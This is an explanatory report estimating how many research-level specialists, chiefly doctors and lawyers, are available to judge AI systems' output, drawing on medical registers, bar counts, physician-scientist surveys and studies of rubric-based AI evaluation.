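# How many research-level specialists could judge AI work, by field

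## What is being counted, and why the answers differ

A research-level specialist is a person who can judge whether new work at the forefront of a field is correct and whether it matters. The companies that build AI systems, and the institutes and academics who test them, rely on such people for oversight, which here means judging whether an AI system's output is right and good enough. Nobody keeps a list of these specialists, so it is hard to say how many there are in mathematics, medicine, law, biology, chemistry or software. Governments, professional bodies and companies instead count related groups, such as licensed doctors, people with doctorates, authors of papers, and freelancers registered on a platform. Their totals for a single field can differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what each body set out to count.

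### Why AI work needs expert judges

An AI developer who wants to know whether a new model gives sound medical or legal advice needs someone who can mark its answers. Marking by hand is slow, so developers often ask experts to mark a small sample, then use those marks to test an automatic grader, usually another AI model, which grades the rest. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) checked its automatic grading against an annotator's marks for 100 rewritten search questions. Each question received an overall mark and four part-marks, all from 0 to 2. Few people could supply 100 such marks for a new argument in algebraic geometry, which is harder to judge than a search question.

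Experts also write the marking criteria, or rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as an explicit set of criteria that turns a judgement of quality into standards a grader can apply. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give points for telling the user to call an ambulance and take points away for a wrong dose. Physicians wrote the weighted criteria for HealthBench, a test built from health conversations. *Rubricon* (2026) uses HealthBench alongside PRBench, which has expert criteria for law and finance, and ProfBench, which has them for physics, consulting and finance.

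Developers also use rubrics in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run with 402 prompts and an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria per prompt, or about 3,000 in total. The AI grader that applied them cost about $12 for the run. Applying criteria therefore costs very little, and the experts' time goes into deciding what the criteria should be. A mistake in a criterion is worse than a mistake in one grade, because the model can learn it.

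Tests also become less useful over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. In their model, a test question distinguishes AI systems best when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading systems, and less well once it has leaked into training data. As systems improve, easy questions no longer distinguish between them, and somebody has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones for this work, since the ten thousand would mostly write questions of easy to medium difficulty. They model the scarcity of hard questions by assuming, not deriving, that a question's cost rises ever faster with its difficulty, and the support they offer is pay data from a single platform.

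AI systems also produce research themselves. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. These were spread over 719 manuscripts, according to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If each problem counts as one result, about 216 (58% of 372) had no Lean version. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 3 withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, a rate of repair they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

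If a proof passes Lean, it correctly proves the statement that was typed in, but Eigner and colleagues leave it to a person to check that this is the statement the mathematician meant. One mismatch they cite is a Lean estimate with m+5 derivatives where there should have been m+4. This check can be quick. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. Medicine and law have nothing like Lean, so anyone judging an answer in those fields has to assess all of it.

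It is unclear how much human judging will remain as AI checkers improve. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for errors in AI-produced solutions. It cut the number of wrong solutions that people had to review by 46% on average compared with simple voting methods. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that people will stay involved however good the checkers get, because people and institutions have to answer for what enters the scientific record. But taking responsibility for a result may need far less time than checking it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem counts as believed only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, which depends on scarce human attention. If Eigner and colleagues are right, a specialist may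 need to read little more than the statement of a computer-checked theorem, but if DeMillo and Lipton are right, somebody must also understand the proof, which would take many more hours.

Judging AI work also means deciding which results matter, which a computer check of correctness cannot do. The mathematician Terence Tao expects mathematicians to keep making that decision and warns that proofs may arrive faster than people can review them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

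### Heads, full-time equivalents, stocks and flows

A headcount is the number of people in a group, regardless of how much each person works in it. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the amount of work one full-time person does, so two half-time people make one. A hospital doctor who spends one working day in five on research adds 1 to the headcount of researchers and 0.2 to the FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the handbook behind most national research statistics, defines both measures, and Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, publishes both. Eurostat warns that headcounts especially are hard to compare between countries, because some countries count only a research body's own staff, not external contributors. FTE is closer to the measure needed for oversight, but the time it counts is already spent on research.

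The choice of group can matter more than the choice of unit. Eurostat counts people as researchers if they conceive or create new knowledge, or manage the projects concerned. A separate series, Human Resources in Science and Technology, includes everyone who has completed tertiary education and everyone in a science or technology job that normally requires it, so its totals are far higher. Neither is a count of research-level specialists. Even the stricter series includes project managers, as well as people who do sound research but could not judge whether a stranger's claimed breakthrough is valid.

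Some sources count a stock, the number of people in a group at one time, while others count a flow, the number who join or leave each year. Doctorates awarded are a flow, and estimating a stock from them requires assuming how long people stay in the field. If a field awards 2,000 doctorates a year and everyone stays for 30 years, the stock settles at 60,000. If half leave straight after graduating, it settles at 30,000. If the yearly number has only recently risen to 2,000, both calculations overestimate the current stock.

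### From a credential to an hour of judging

Estimating usable expert time from a published total takes several narrowing steps. The table illustrates them with an invented field and invented shares. Each share applies to the people left after the previous step.

| Step | Share kept | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| People with the credential | | 100,000 people |
| Active in the field | 60% | 60,000 people |
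| At research level | 10% | 6,000 people |
| In the right subfield for one piece of work | 2% | 120 people |
| Willing to take part | 25% | 30 people |
| Hours, at 50 per person per year | | 1,500 hours a year |

With a working year of 1,800 hours, the 100,000 credential holders yield 0.83 of a full-time person for that one subfield (1,500 ÷ 1,800).

The first cut removes people who have retired, changed career or moved into management. The next removes practitioners who use their field's knowledge without doing research that extends it, as most people in a licensed profession do. The subfield step leaves 120 people, who form the judging pool, meaning those able to judge one particular piece of work. A comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) illustrates what subfield knowledge adds. Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques,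 and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart". A reader from elsewhere in mathematics could follow the same pages and miss where the idea came from. However, a solution that joins distant subfields may need a judge from each.

Counting only the specialists who are willing to judge AI work lowers the total further, and this reduction may be growing. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) notes that large publishers report submissions growing by around 20% a year or more, while editors find it harder to recruit qualified reviewers. At 20% a year, submissions double in a little under four years. Journals and AI developers are asking many of the same people. Their available hours are the time they can give after their other duties, and 50 hours a year is a little over one week's work.

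The subfield step applies only when the question is about one piece of work. For the invented field as a whole, 6,000 people × 25% × 50 hours is 75,000 hours, or about 42 FTE. That larger figure is useful only if the work is spread across subfields roughly as the people are. If an AI company releases fifty results in one small subfield, the thirty willing people there have 1,500 hours between them, or 30 hours per result, even if specialists in other subfields have time free.

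Errors in the shares multiply. If the 10%, the 2% and the 25% could each be anywhere from half to double the stated value, the estimate of 30 people could be anywhere from about 4 to 240, a 64-fold range from three guesses that each look reasonable. A simpler error is to apply a percentage to the wrong group. The 6,000 people at research level are 10% of those active in the field but 6% of all credential holders, and a survey might report either percentage. Applying the 6% to the 60,000 active people excludes the inactive ones twice and gives 3,600.

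### What each kind of evidence counts

- Licence registers count the people whom an official body permits to practise a profession such as medicine or law.
- Doctorates awarded count the new holders of a research degree each year.
- Workforce surveys estimate how many people work in an occupation or on research, and sometimes how much of their time it takes.
- Developer surveys help to estimate how many people write software, under definitions that may or may not include hobbyists and students.
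- Publication databases count author names with recent papers, after software has tried to work out which names belong to the same person.
- The networks that AI data companies report count the people a company says it can call on, whether or not they have done any work.
- Studies in which experts judged AI output count people who did the judging, usually in small numbers.

Registers and counts of doctorates are near the top of the table, and publication databases are around the middle. Only the studies record people judging AI work, and their participants are whoever the researchers could recruit, so they are little help in estimating how many others could have done the same. Any estimate that goes from the top of the table to the bottom has to combine several of these sources, usually by assuming what share of the people at one level also belong to the next.

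### The credential as a stand-in

The table lists credentials first because records of them exist. A medical licence shows that a person once met the standard for treating patients, and a doctorate shows that a person once completed a piece of research, perhaps thirty years ago on a subject that has since changed. Neither shows whether the holder can find the flaw in a new result.

Even active researchers miss flaws in their own papers. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, charts the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 papers from before August 2026 on the preprint server arXiv. Just under 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had an error that was simple to fix. Most of these papers' authors presumably hold a doctorate or are close to one. Gehrunger adds that many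 colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them and sometimes catch serious mistakes this way, so what a specialist can judge depends partly on the tools available.

Esposito and Zhang set a stricter standard for people who write hard tests, who are in their words "not simply the most credentialed slice" of a profession. These people need knowledge of the field, judgement that no rule book captures, and an understanding of how AI systems fail and how to design a test. Esposito and Zhang call the few who have all of this "the evaluative 1%", though nobody has measured their actual share. Their evidence covers just over 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, and comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium over their main job about 28 percentage points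 larger than workers on the easiest quarter, after the analysis adjusted for credentials, experience and field. Something that credentials do not record seems to raise pay. But the analysis compares tasks by difficulty, so it gives only indirect evidence about the people doing them. And since everyone in the data has a credential, it cannot show how people without one would have done.

Some people can judge research-level work but lack the qualification or registration used to count specialists. A final-year doctoral student may know one narrow problem better than any professor in the department. A doctor who trained abroad may be missing from the register of the country where she now does research, and the physicist Freeman Dyson never took a doctorate. The research-level step can remove a licence holder who cannot judge new work, but no step adds a capable person who was missing from the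 starting total. This omission is probably small for medicine. Software has no general licence, so the first row of the table would have to come from another kind of count.

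## Doctors: medical registers and the small share who do research

Almost every country licenses its doctors, so an estimate for medicine can start from official records. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (Knight, Bienhoff and colleagues, The Lancet Public Health, September 2026) estimates that the world had 15.1 million doctors in 2023, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 13.1 to 18.2 million. The study is part of the Global Burden of Disease project, which produces comparable health statistics for 204 countries and territories. Few doctors do much research. In the United States, between 0.5% and 1.3% do it as their main work, depending on the definition.

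### How the world total is built

Licence registers can include doctors who no longer practise, so adding the registers up would not give a reliable total. A census or household survey records people's current jobs, so it leaves those doctors out, but a small survey may reach only a handful of doctors.

Knight and colleagues assembled 5,882 country-years of data, where a country-year is one country's figure for one year. About two-thirds (3,888) came from administrative records, mostly from databases run by the World Health Organization (WHO) and Eurostat. Another 1,816 came from surveys, 82 from censuses and 96 from published research. The team matched the job titles to one international classification of occupations, then adjusted the administrative figures to make them consistent with the surveys and censuses.

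A statistical model fills the gaps. It first predicts each country's number of doctors per 10,000 people from the country's level of development, its health spending per person and the share of its workers in professional jobs. It then smooths the differences between the predictions and the data, using information from other years and places. Finally, it moves the smoothed curve towards the actual data, more strongly where the data are precise, and generates 250 possible values for each country and year. The estimate is the average of these values, and the uncertainty interval is the range of the middle 95%.

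The intervals are wide where data are poor. The estimate for Ukraine is 40.6 doctors per 10,000 people, with an interval from 15.6 to 93.6, compared with 29.9 (25.8 to 35.6) for the United States. China affects the world total more than Ukraine does. Its estimate of 31.7 per 10,000 implies about 4.5 million doctors in a population of about 1.42 billion, with an interval from 3.4 to 5.9 million.

An earlier round of the same project estimated that there were 12.8 million doctors in 2019 (9.7 to 16.6 million), a figure quoted in Health Systems Facts' *health system personnel*. The newer estimate is 2.3 million higher, but the difference is not a reliable measure of four years' growth, because Knight and colleagues had 1,459 more country-years of data and changed how they adjust administrative records. The two intervals also overlap widely.

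WHO's own series, *National health workforce accounts* (2026), uses official data that countries report. The coverage, timing, quality and completeness of such data still vary considerably between countries, according to the notes to WHO's statistics site, *The Global Health Observatory*. The series is not an independent check on the figure of 15.1 million doctors, because much of the data behind that figure came from it. For all health workers together, WHO's figure is 70 million, according to Kommersant's *ВОЗ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, while the Lancet study by Knight and colleagues gives 122.1 million. Much of the gap probably comes from which jobs each total includes. In the Lancet study, doctors, nurses, midwives, community health workers, and pharmacists and dentists with their assistants add up to 71.2 million. The other 51 million or so include personal care workers, health-care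 aides, psychologists and traditional healers.

A quarter of the world's doctors, and a third of those in high-income countries, are over 55, according to a WHO analysis described in *Personal-Engpass* (Holley-Spiess, 2026). The worldwide quarter is about 3.8 million of 15.1 million doctors, and WHO expects them to retire within ten years. Counts of working doctors will then exclude them, but a surgeon who retired last year can still judge a plan for an operation and may have more free time than one who is still working, although that knowledge goes out of date as practice changes.

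### Specialists and their titles

Most questions about AI work in medicine concern one branch of it, but international totals do not count doctors by branch. Knight and colleagues leave estimates by specialty to future studies. The United Nations indicator for doctors per head counts generalists and specialists together, according to the definition in *Compare national and global data*. International sources therefore yield only national totals, such as about 4.5 million doctors in China, 1.5 million in India and 440,000 in Germany (each country's density in the Lancet study times its population).

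The United States had 937,035 active doctors in 2020, according to Garrison and Ley (2022), in *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Engaged in Research in the US* (Browne, 2024) used a 2022 survey of 5,917 practising doctors by the Association of American Medical Colleges, which put 30.9% of doctors in primary care, 17.5% in medical specialties, 18.2% in surgery and 33.4% in other fields. Applying these shares to the 2020 total gives about 290,000 doctors in primary care, 164,000 in medical specialties, 171,000 in surgery and 313,000 in other fields. That makes roughly 647,000 specialists (69.1% of the total), if a specialist means any doctor outside primary care.

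Other countries define specialists differently. In Germany, general practice is a specialist qualification with its own training and examination. By that standard, most of the 290,000 American primary care doctors would also count as specialists, and the US total could approach 937,035. Britain registers general practitioners separately from specialists. Cardiology is a specialty in Britain but a subspecialty of internal medicine in the United States, so a table of main specialties would list British cardiologists separately but might count American ones as internists.

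What a specialist title certifies also differs between countries. In the United States, a state licence lets a doctor practise medicine in general, and private boards certify specialists, usually after an examination. Elsewhere, a ministry or medical chamber may award the title, after training of a different length. Adding national specialist counts together would therefore mix people with different training, and the narrower certificates within each specialty add further differences.

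### Two measures of who does research

A physician-scientist is a doctor whose main work is research. The American Medical Association asks US doctors each year what their major activity is, and in 2020 Garrison and Ley found that 12,289 of 937,035 active doctors, or 1.3%, had answered "research". The figure is still cited in policy debate. *Sustaining the Biomedical Workforce*, the National Academy of Medicine's summary of a September 2025 workshop, reports that Jennifer Kwan of Yale University gave 1.3% as the current share.

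In Browne's survey, doctors reported what percentage of their working time they spend on research in a typical week. About 14% reported any. Of that 14%, 83.6% spent 10% of their time or less on research, 12.8% spent between 11% and 50%, and 3.6% spent more than half. The last group is 0.5% of all doctors, well under half the 1.3% in the other measure.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences between the questions doctors were asked. A doctor who spends 40% of the week on research, 35% on patients and 25% on teaching could truthfully name research as her major activity, but Browne's survey would count her among those who spend 11% to 50% of their time on research. About 1.8% of all doctors are in that group. If 44% of them (0.8 ÷ 1.8) named research as their major activity, adding them would raise Browne's 0.5% to 1.3%, and the two measures would agree.

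The surveys also reached different people. *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists* (Garrison and Deschamps, 2014) reports that the Medical Association's definition of research includes doctors on research fellowships. Browne's survey went to practising doctors, so it may have missed people with medical degrees who stopped seeing patients to work in a laboratory. Only 29 respondents were in Browne's top band, so the 0.5% estimate has an interval of 0.3% to 0.9%.

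Counting time instead of people changes the picture again. Suppose doctors in Browne's three bands spend 5%, 30% and 75% of their time on research, roughly the middle of each band. Then research takes up about 1.5% of all US doctors' time:

(11.7% × 5%) + (1.8% × 30%) + (0.5% × 75%) = 0.59% + 0.54% + 0.38% ≈ 1.5%

That is about 14,000 full-time equivalents among 937,035 doctors. This estimate uses the middle of each band. Using the bottom gives 0.6%, and using the top gives 2.6%. With the middle values, doctors who do research for half a day a week or less contribute more of the total than doctors who do little besides research.

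### The case for counting more doctors

That arithmetic is a reason to use a broader definition. At the National Academy of Medicine's workshop, Elena Fuentes-Afflick of the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended broader terms such as "research-engaged physicians", and Browne argues that studies of physician-scientists alone cover an essential part of the group but not all of it. Nearly 38% of the research-engaged doctors in Browne's survey had no link to an academic health centre, and 84% did clinical research, meaning research with patients. A cancer doctor in a small town who enrols patients in drug trials one morning a week may know better than a full-time laboratory scientist which side effects make people stop taking a drug, so her opinion would be useful in judging whether patients would stay in a trial proposed by an AI system.

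But 14% is a generous figure, because doctors decided for themselves what counted as research and Browne could not check what they meant. About a fifth of the group said they did research on education. Some may have counted helping to recruit patients for somebody else's trial, which does not show that a doctor could find a flaw in the trial's design.

If the cut-off is more than a tenth of working time spent on research, 2.3% of doctors qualify (1.8% + 0.5%). This includes people who combine serious research with clinical work, whom the half-time rule excludes, and leaves out most occasional participants. The cut-off is arbitrary, and time spent is only a rough sign of ability, but for counting possible judges of medical research, 2.3% seems more sensible than 14% or 0.5%.

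### The decline since the 1980s

The Medical Association has asked its question for four decades, so the answers can show a trend even if they miss part-time researchers. The figures up to 2011 come from Garrison and Deschamps, and the last figure comes from Garrison and Ley.

| Year | US doctors whose major activity is research | Share of active doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 16,743 | 3.6% |
| 1985 | 23,268 | 4.6% |
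| 1986 | 17,847 | 3.4% |
| 1995 | 14,340 | 2.2% |
| 2004 | 14,410 | 1.8% |
| 2011 | 13,557 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 12,289 | 1.3% |

The mid-1980s peak is suspect, because more than 5,400 doctors can hardly have given up research in a single year. A change in how the Association collected or classified answers seems more likely. Between 1982 and 2020, the number of physician-scientists fell by 27%, while their share of active doctors fell by almost two-thirds. Most of the fall in the share comes from growth in the profession. If the number of physician-scientists had stayed at 16,743, their share would still have fallen to 1.8% by 2020. Growth therefore accounts for 1.8 of the 2.3 percentage points lost, and the loss of researchers accounts for the other 0.5. For anyone looking for people to judge AI work, the loss of 4,454 physician-scientists matters more than the fall in their share.

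Other indicators have risen. Garrison and Ley report that the number of doctors with full-time posts at US medical schools rose by 28% between 2011 and 2020, though almost all the growth was in clinical departments, where many staff mainly treat patients. They also count first-time winners of the R01, the main grant with which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds an independent researcher. Among doctors without a PhD, the number rose from 219 in 2015 to 344 in 2020, an increase of 57%. Starting from 2015 makes the growth look larger, since the same group had 282 first-time winners in 2010. Garrison and Ley hesitate to draw a firm conclusion, partly because the NIH has stopped publishing much of the data by type of degree.

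The number of new researchers looks barely sufficient. Doctors without a PhD were 46 on average when they won their first R01 in 2020, a year older than in 2011. If an independent research career lasts 20 to 25 years from that point, keeping the total at 12,289 requires about 490 to 610 new researchers a year. In 2020, 559 doctors won a first R01, including those who also have a PhD. This comparison is rough because some physician-scientists work in industry or never hold an R01. At the workshop, David Ginsburg of the University of Michigan blamed health systems that measure doctors by the volume of care they deliver and leave them little protected time for research. Kwan reported a 2024 survey in which 49% of 260 respondents had considered leaving their career.

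### From US shares to a world total

Multiplying the US shares by the 15.1 million doctors in the world gives a first idea of scale.

| Definition | Share of US doctors | US doctors (of 937,035) | World, if the share held everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any research | 14% | 131,000 | 2.1 million |
| More than a tenth of working time | 2.3% | 21,600 | 347,000 |
| Research as major activity | 1.3% | 12,289 | 196,000 |
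| More than half of working time | 0.5% | 4,700 | 76,000 |

The last row is sensitive to rounding. The workshop summary gives the half-time group as "almost 4 percent" of the 14%. Using 4% gives 0.56% of doctors, or about 85,000 worldwide, while Browne's unrounded 3.6% gives the 76,000 in that row. The survey's margin of error matters more, since its range of 0.3% to 0.9% corresponds to 45,000 to 136,000 of the world's 15.1 million doctors.

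The larger problem is assuming that the rest of the world resembles the United States, which has only about 7% of the world's doctors. To do research, doctors need laboratories, grants and hospitals that can spare staff. The NIH alone had a budget of $41 billion in 2020, and few countries have anything similar. Sub-Saharan Africa has 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people, so a hospital there loses far more of its capacity to treat patients than a US hospital does when it gives a doctor a day for research.

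High-income countries have about 4.0 million doctors (36.5 per 10,000 people in a population of roughly 1.1 billion). If the 1.3% share holds there and is a quarter as high elsewhere, there would be 52,000 physician-scientists in high-income countries and 36,000 among the other 11.1 million doctors. The total would be 88,000 instead of 196,000. The quarter is a guess, but the difference shows how much of the larger figure depends on places with no comparable survey.

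The US share could also be too low for some countries. Ivy Ng of Singapore Health Services told the workshop that Singapore had raised its proportion of physician-scientists from 1% to 10% after the government set a national plan for biomedical science and hospitals built training paths for researchers. Either figure may be based on a looser definition than the US share, but such a steep rise suggests that the share depends heavily on policy.

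Asking doctors what share of their working time they spend on research could also miss much of the research they do outside regular hours, depending on whether they count that time as work. *German radiation oncology's next generation*, a survey of young staff who treat cancer with radiation, found that about 70% of the doctors did no research during regular working hours, yet only 13.5% had no research project. *Balancing barriers*, another survey of young people in the same specialty, found that among doctors who did research, 74.5% of the men and 59.3% of the women did it outside their contracted hours.

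The two figures being multiplied also count doctors differently. The Lancet study's surveys and censuses classify people by their current occupation, so a medically qualified person who works full time in a laboratory may be recorded as a biologist and left out of the 15.1 million. The Medical Association still counts that person as a doctor.

### Practising specialist or researcher

The relevant number depends on what needs judging. If an AI system advises a patient to stop a blood thinner five days before an operation, the best judge is a surgeon or anaesthetist who makes that decision every week. She knows the usual practice, the exceptions, and what happens when a patient misunderstands the instruction, even if she has never published a paper. Judges for such questions can come from the large pool of practising specialists, which in the US means some part of the 647,000.

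Judging a claim that blocking a certain protein shrinks tumours in mice requires knowing how such experiments go wrong, and a medical licence helps little with that. In 2020, 1,684 of the 2,243 researchers who won a first R01 (75%) had a PhD and no medical degree, so a count of physician-scientists leaves out most of the people able to judge laboratory work in medicine.

Deciding whether a new trial should change treatment takes both research and clinical knowledge, because it means judging whether the comparison was fair and whether the patients in the trial resemble those who come to the clinic. Two people can divide that work. Fewer people can do both than the number of physician-scientists suggests, because some physician-scientists no longer treat patients. *From Bedside to Bench Without Return* (2026) examined the leaders of NIH-funded surgical research. In 2024, 93.2% of those with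 medical degrees held clinical credentials, but only 66.6% had received payments from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. That gap had widened from 22.6 to 26.6 percentage points in ten years. Medicare payments are an imperfect sign of practice, since a surgeon whose patients are mostly young may receive none. If the same two-thirds applied to all 12,289 US physician-scientists, about 8,200 would also be treating patients, across all specialties.

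## Lawyers: bar registers and specialist practice

Most countries license lawyers through a bar association, a court or a ministry. Official counts for the United States, China, India and Brazil add up to about 5.6 million people, but the countries use different rules for whom to count. A lawyer's licence covers only one legal system, so a Brazilian lawyer could not easily judge advice on Irish tenancy law, although a Brazilian heart surgeon could judge a plan for an operation in Ireland.

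### What the national counts include

| Jurisdiction | Lawyers | Date | Group covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,374,720 | 2025 | Active lawyers, by state of home or office |
| China | 830,000 | September 2025 | Holders of a practice certificate |
| India | 2,013,081 | Varies by state | Everyone enrolled with a state bar council |
| Brazil | 1,370,476 | October 2023 | Everyone registered with the national bar |
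| Ireland | 16,089 | End of 2025 | Practising solicitors and barristers |

The US figure in 2Civility's *U.S. Lawyer Population Grows for First Time Since 2020* comes from the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA asks each state's licensing body to count only lawyers who are both active and resident, so that someone with licences in three states counts once. But states define "active" and "resident" differently, according to the ABA's *2023-24 National Lawyer Population Survey* (2024), and ten states and territories sent no current data that year, so the ABA reused their old figures. Changes in how lawyers are counted can also look like changes in the number of lawyers. Maryland's count jumped from 24,142 to 38,800 in 2017, when the ABA switched to a source that did not track residence. Alabama's fell by 19% in 2022, when the state began to separate inactive lawyers from active ones.

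Washington, D.C. has had the largest effect. Its count halved in 2020, from 56,135 to 27,743, when it stopped including lawyers with suburban addresses. The ABA seems to have reversed this since. The 2024 survey put the national total at 1,322,649, but 2Civility gives the 2024 total as 1,355,963, which is 33,314 higher. MyCase, which sells software to law firms, quotes an ABA figure of 65,824 for Washington in 2025, or 32,695 more than in the 2024 survey. A revised count for Washington could therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the two national totals. The national total grew 1.4% from 2024 to 2025 if both figures come from the newer series, but comparing 2025 with the older survey would give 3.9%.

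An American licence does not depend on the type of work, so the total includes company lawyers, government lawyers and people who never appear in court. States differ on whether a sitting judge stays on the active list. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found only about 747,750 lawyers in paid employment in May 2024, according to LawFuel's *Legal Pay Watch*. That survey omits the self-employed, including many law firm partners, and counts judges separately. Some of the other roughly 627,000 licence holders must work outside law, but neither source gives the number.

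China's count is narrower. It includes only people who hold a practice certificate and act for a client, so passing the national legal examination is not enough (China Justice Observer, *Are There Lawyers in China?*). Of the 651,600 lawyers at the end of 2022, about 77% practised full time, 15% were government lawyers, 5% (about 29,900) worked for companies and 2% practised part time, according to the same site's *China Publishes 2022 Data on Chinese Lawyers* (2023). The small number of company lawyers suggests that many legal staff in Chinese companies have no certificate. The count also excludes serving judges and prosecutors.

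China had 830,000 lawyers by September 2025, according to the justice minister, He Rong, in Xinhua's *China advances public legal services* (2025). That is a rise of 27% in under three years. Experience may not have grown as fast. China Justice Observer's *China Sees Lawyer Boom over 5 Years, But Legal Services Market Lags* (2023) reports that in the five years to 2022 the number of lawyers rose by more than 10% a year, while the number of cases sometimes fell.

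India's figure is the largest and probably the least precise. LawChakra, a legal news site, adds up the enrolments of the state bar councils, and a fifth of those enrolments (400,016) are in Uttar Pradesh. Enrolled advocates may not be practising. In Ireland, 25,364 solicitors (lawyers who mostly advise clients directly) were on the roll at the end of 2025, but only 12,961 (51%) had a practising certificate, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Snapshot of the Solicitors' Profession 2025*. If the same share applied in India, about 1.03 million of its enrolled advocates would be practising. Ireland is a poor model for India, but the calculation illustrates how much enrolment could overstate the number in practice.

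In Brazil, *Lei 8906* (1994) allows only people registered with the national bar, the OAB, to practise law or call themselves *advogado*. Government lawyers can register, but there are limits on their practice. For example, public employees may not act against the authority that pays them, according to the OAB's edition of the law. The register has grown by 83% since 2012, when it had 750,000 names. The OAB's *Perfil ADV* (2024) found that 29% of lawyers had been registered for five years or less and 24%, or about 330,000, for more than 20 years. Length of registration is a crude measure of experience, but few other national counts include it.

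The European Union has no common register, and its member states license lawyers separately and define the profession differently. German company lawyers can belong to the bar, for example, while French ones generally do not. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe says it represents more than a million lawyers, but some of its member bars are outside the Union. Ireland accounts for only a small share of the Union's lawyers. PILA's *LSRA Report Highlights Rising Numbers Entering Legal Professions* (2026) counts 3,128 practising barristers, who specialise in court work, in addition to the 12,961 solicitors.

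### Twelve million or twenty million

A 2024 report by the International Bar Association (IBA), a worldwide organisation of lawyers and bar associations, is the source of two very different world totals. The Judicial College of Victoria, in Australia, cites it for "over 12 million lawyers". The IBA's own press release, *Economic impact of the legal profession valued at $1.6tn* (2024), refers to more than 20 million lawyers, paralegals and support staff. Both are faithful to the report, in which the IBA (2024) adds up three groups:

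12 million lawyers + 4 million paralegals + 4 million operational and administrative staff = 20 million

The IBA is partly responsible for this confusion because elsewhere in the report it calls all 20 million people "legal professionals" and gives their share of the world's population as 0.25%. The 12 million lawyers alone would be about 0.15%. Neither total includes a further 14 million jobs that the IBA attributes to suppliers, such as translators, and to the wider economy.

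For oversight, 12 million is the better starting point, but it is not directly comparable with any of the national counts. The IBA's definition of a lawyer includes judges, prosecutors and academics as well as private, company and government lawyers. The report cites bar associations, the World Bank, a survey of company legal departments and a McKinsey database as its sources. Some bar associations leave out judges and others include people who no longer practise, so the total may undercount lawyers in some countries and overcount them in others. The IBA accepts that accurate counting is difficult, especially where people without formal legal training provide legal services. The four large national counts add up to 5.6 million, equal to 47% of the 12 million.

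### One licence, one legal system

Even an exact world total would be little help in working out who could judge a particular piece of legal work. China, for example, has more than one legal system. Its amended Lawyers Law, in force since 1 September 2026, lets lawyers from Hong Kong and Macau who pass a special examination practise in nine cities in Guangdong province, but only on a prescribed range of matters. Just over 340 of these lawyers were working in Shenzhen at the end of 2025, nearly 60% of the provincial total, according to 伊 (2026), in *连续多年人数猛增，深圳执业律师突破3万人 经济第三市也是“律师第三市*. That implies fewer than 600 across the province, where two cities alone have 60,000 lawyers.

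An AI system might draft advice on Irish tenancy law. The people licensed to give such advice are among Ireland's 16,089 practising lawyers, who make up 0.13% of the IBA's figure of 12 million lawyers. Most of the lawyers in Ireland do other kinds of work. A developer whose system answers legal questions in fifty countries needs separate lawyers to judge the answers for each country.

Some legal knowledge applies in more than one jurisdiction. Courts in Hong Kong, Australia and England all reason from earlier cases, so a barrister from one can often tell whether an argument made in another is coherent. International arbitration and treaty law have specialists in many countries. A foreign lawyer could also notice that an AI system had contradicted itself or misread a contract, but would be much less likely to notice that it had missed a local statute, an omission that can make the whole answer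 wrong.

### Three routes to the American specialists

The ABA's total does not separate specialists from other lawyers, because an American licence lets its holder take almost any kind of case. Three other sources give partial counts of specialists: specialist certificates, the patent register, and law schools together with appeal courts. The figures given here for all three are approximate.

Several states certify specialists, as do private bodies that the ABA accredits. Texas has one of the larger schemes, which requires years of experience in the field, references and an examination. Around 7,000 of the state's 99,867 active lawyers, or 7%, hold a certificate. If the same share of all 1,374,720 lawyers in the country were certified, there would be about 96,000 certified specialists. The real number is lower, because many states run no scheme of their own.

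Certificates help lawyers advertise to the public, so a divorce lawyer has more reason to get one than a mergers lawyer, whose clients already know her reputation. A count of certificates therefore leaves out most mergers specialists. It also includes lawyers who know the settled law of their field well but would struggle with a new question, because the examination mostly tests settled law.

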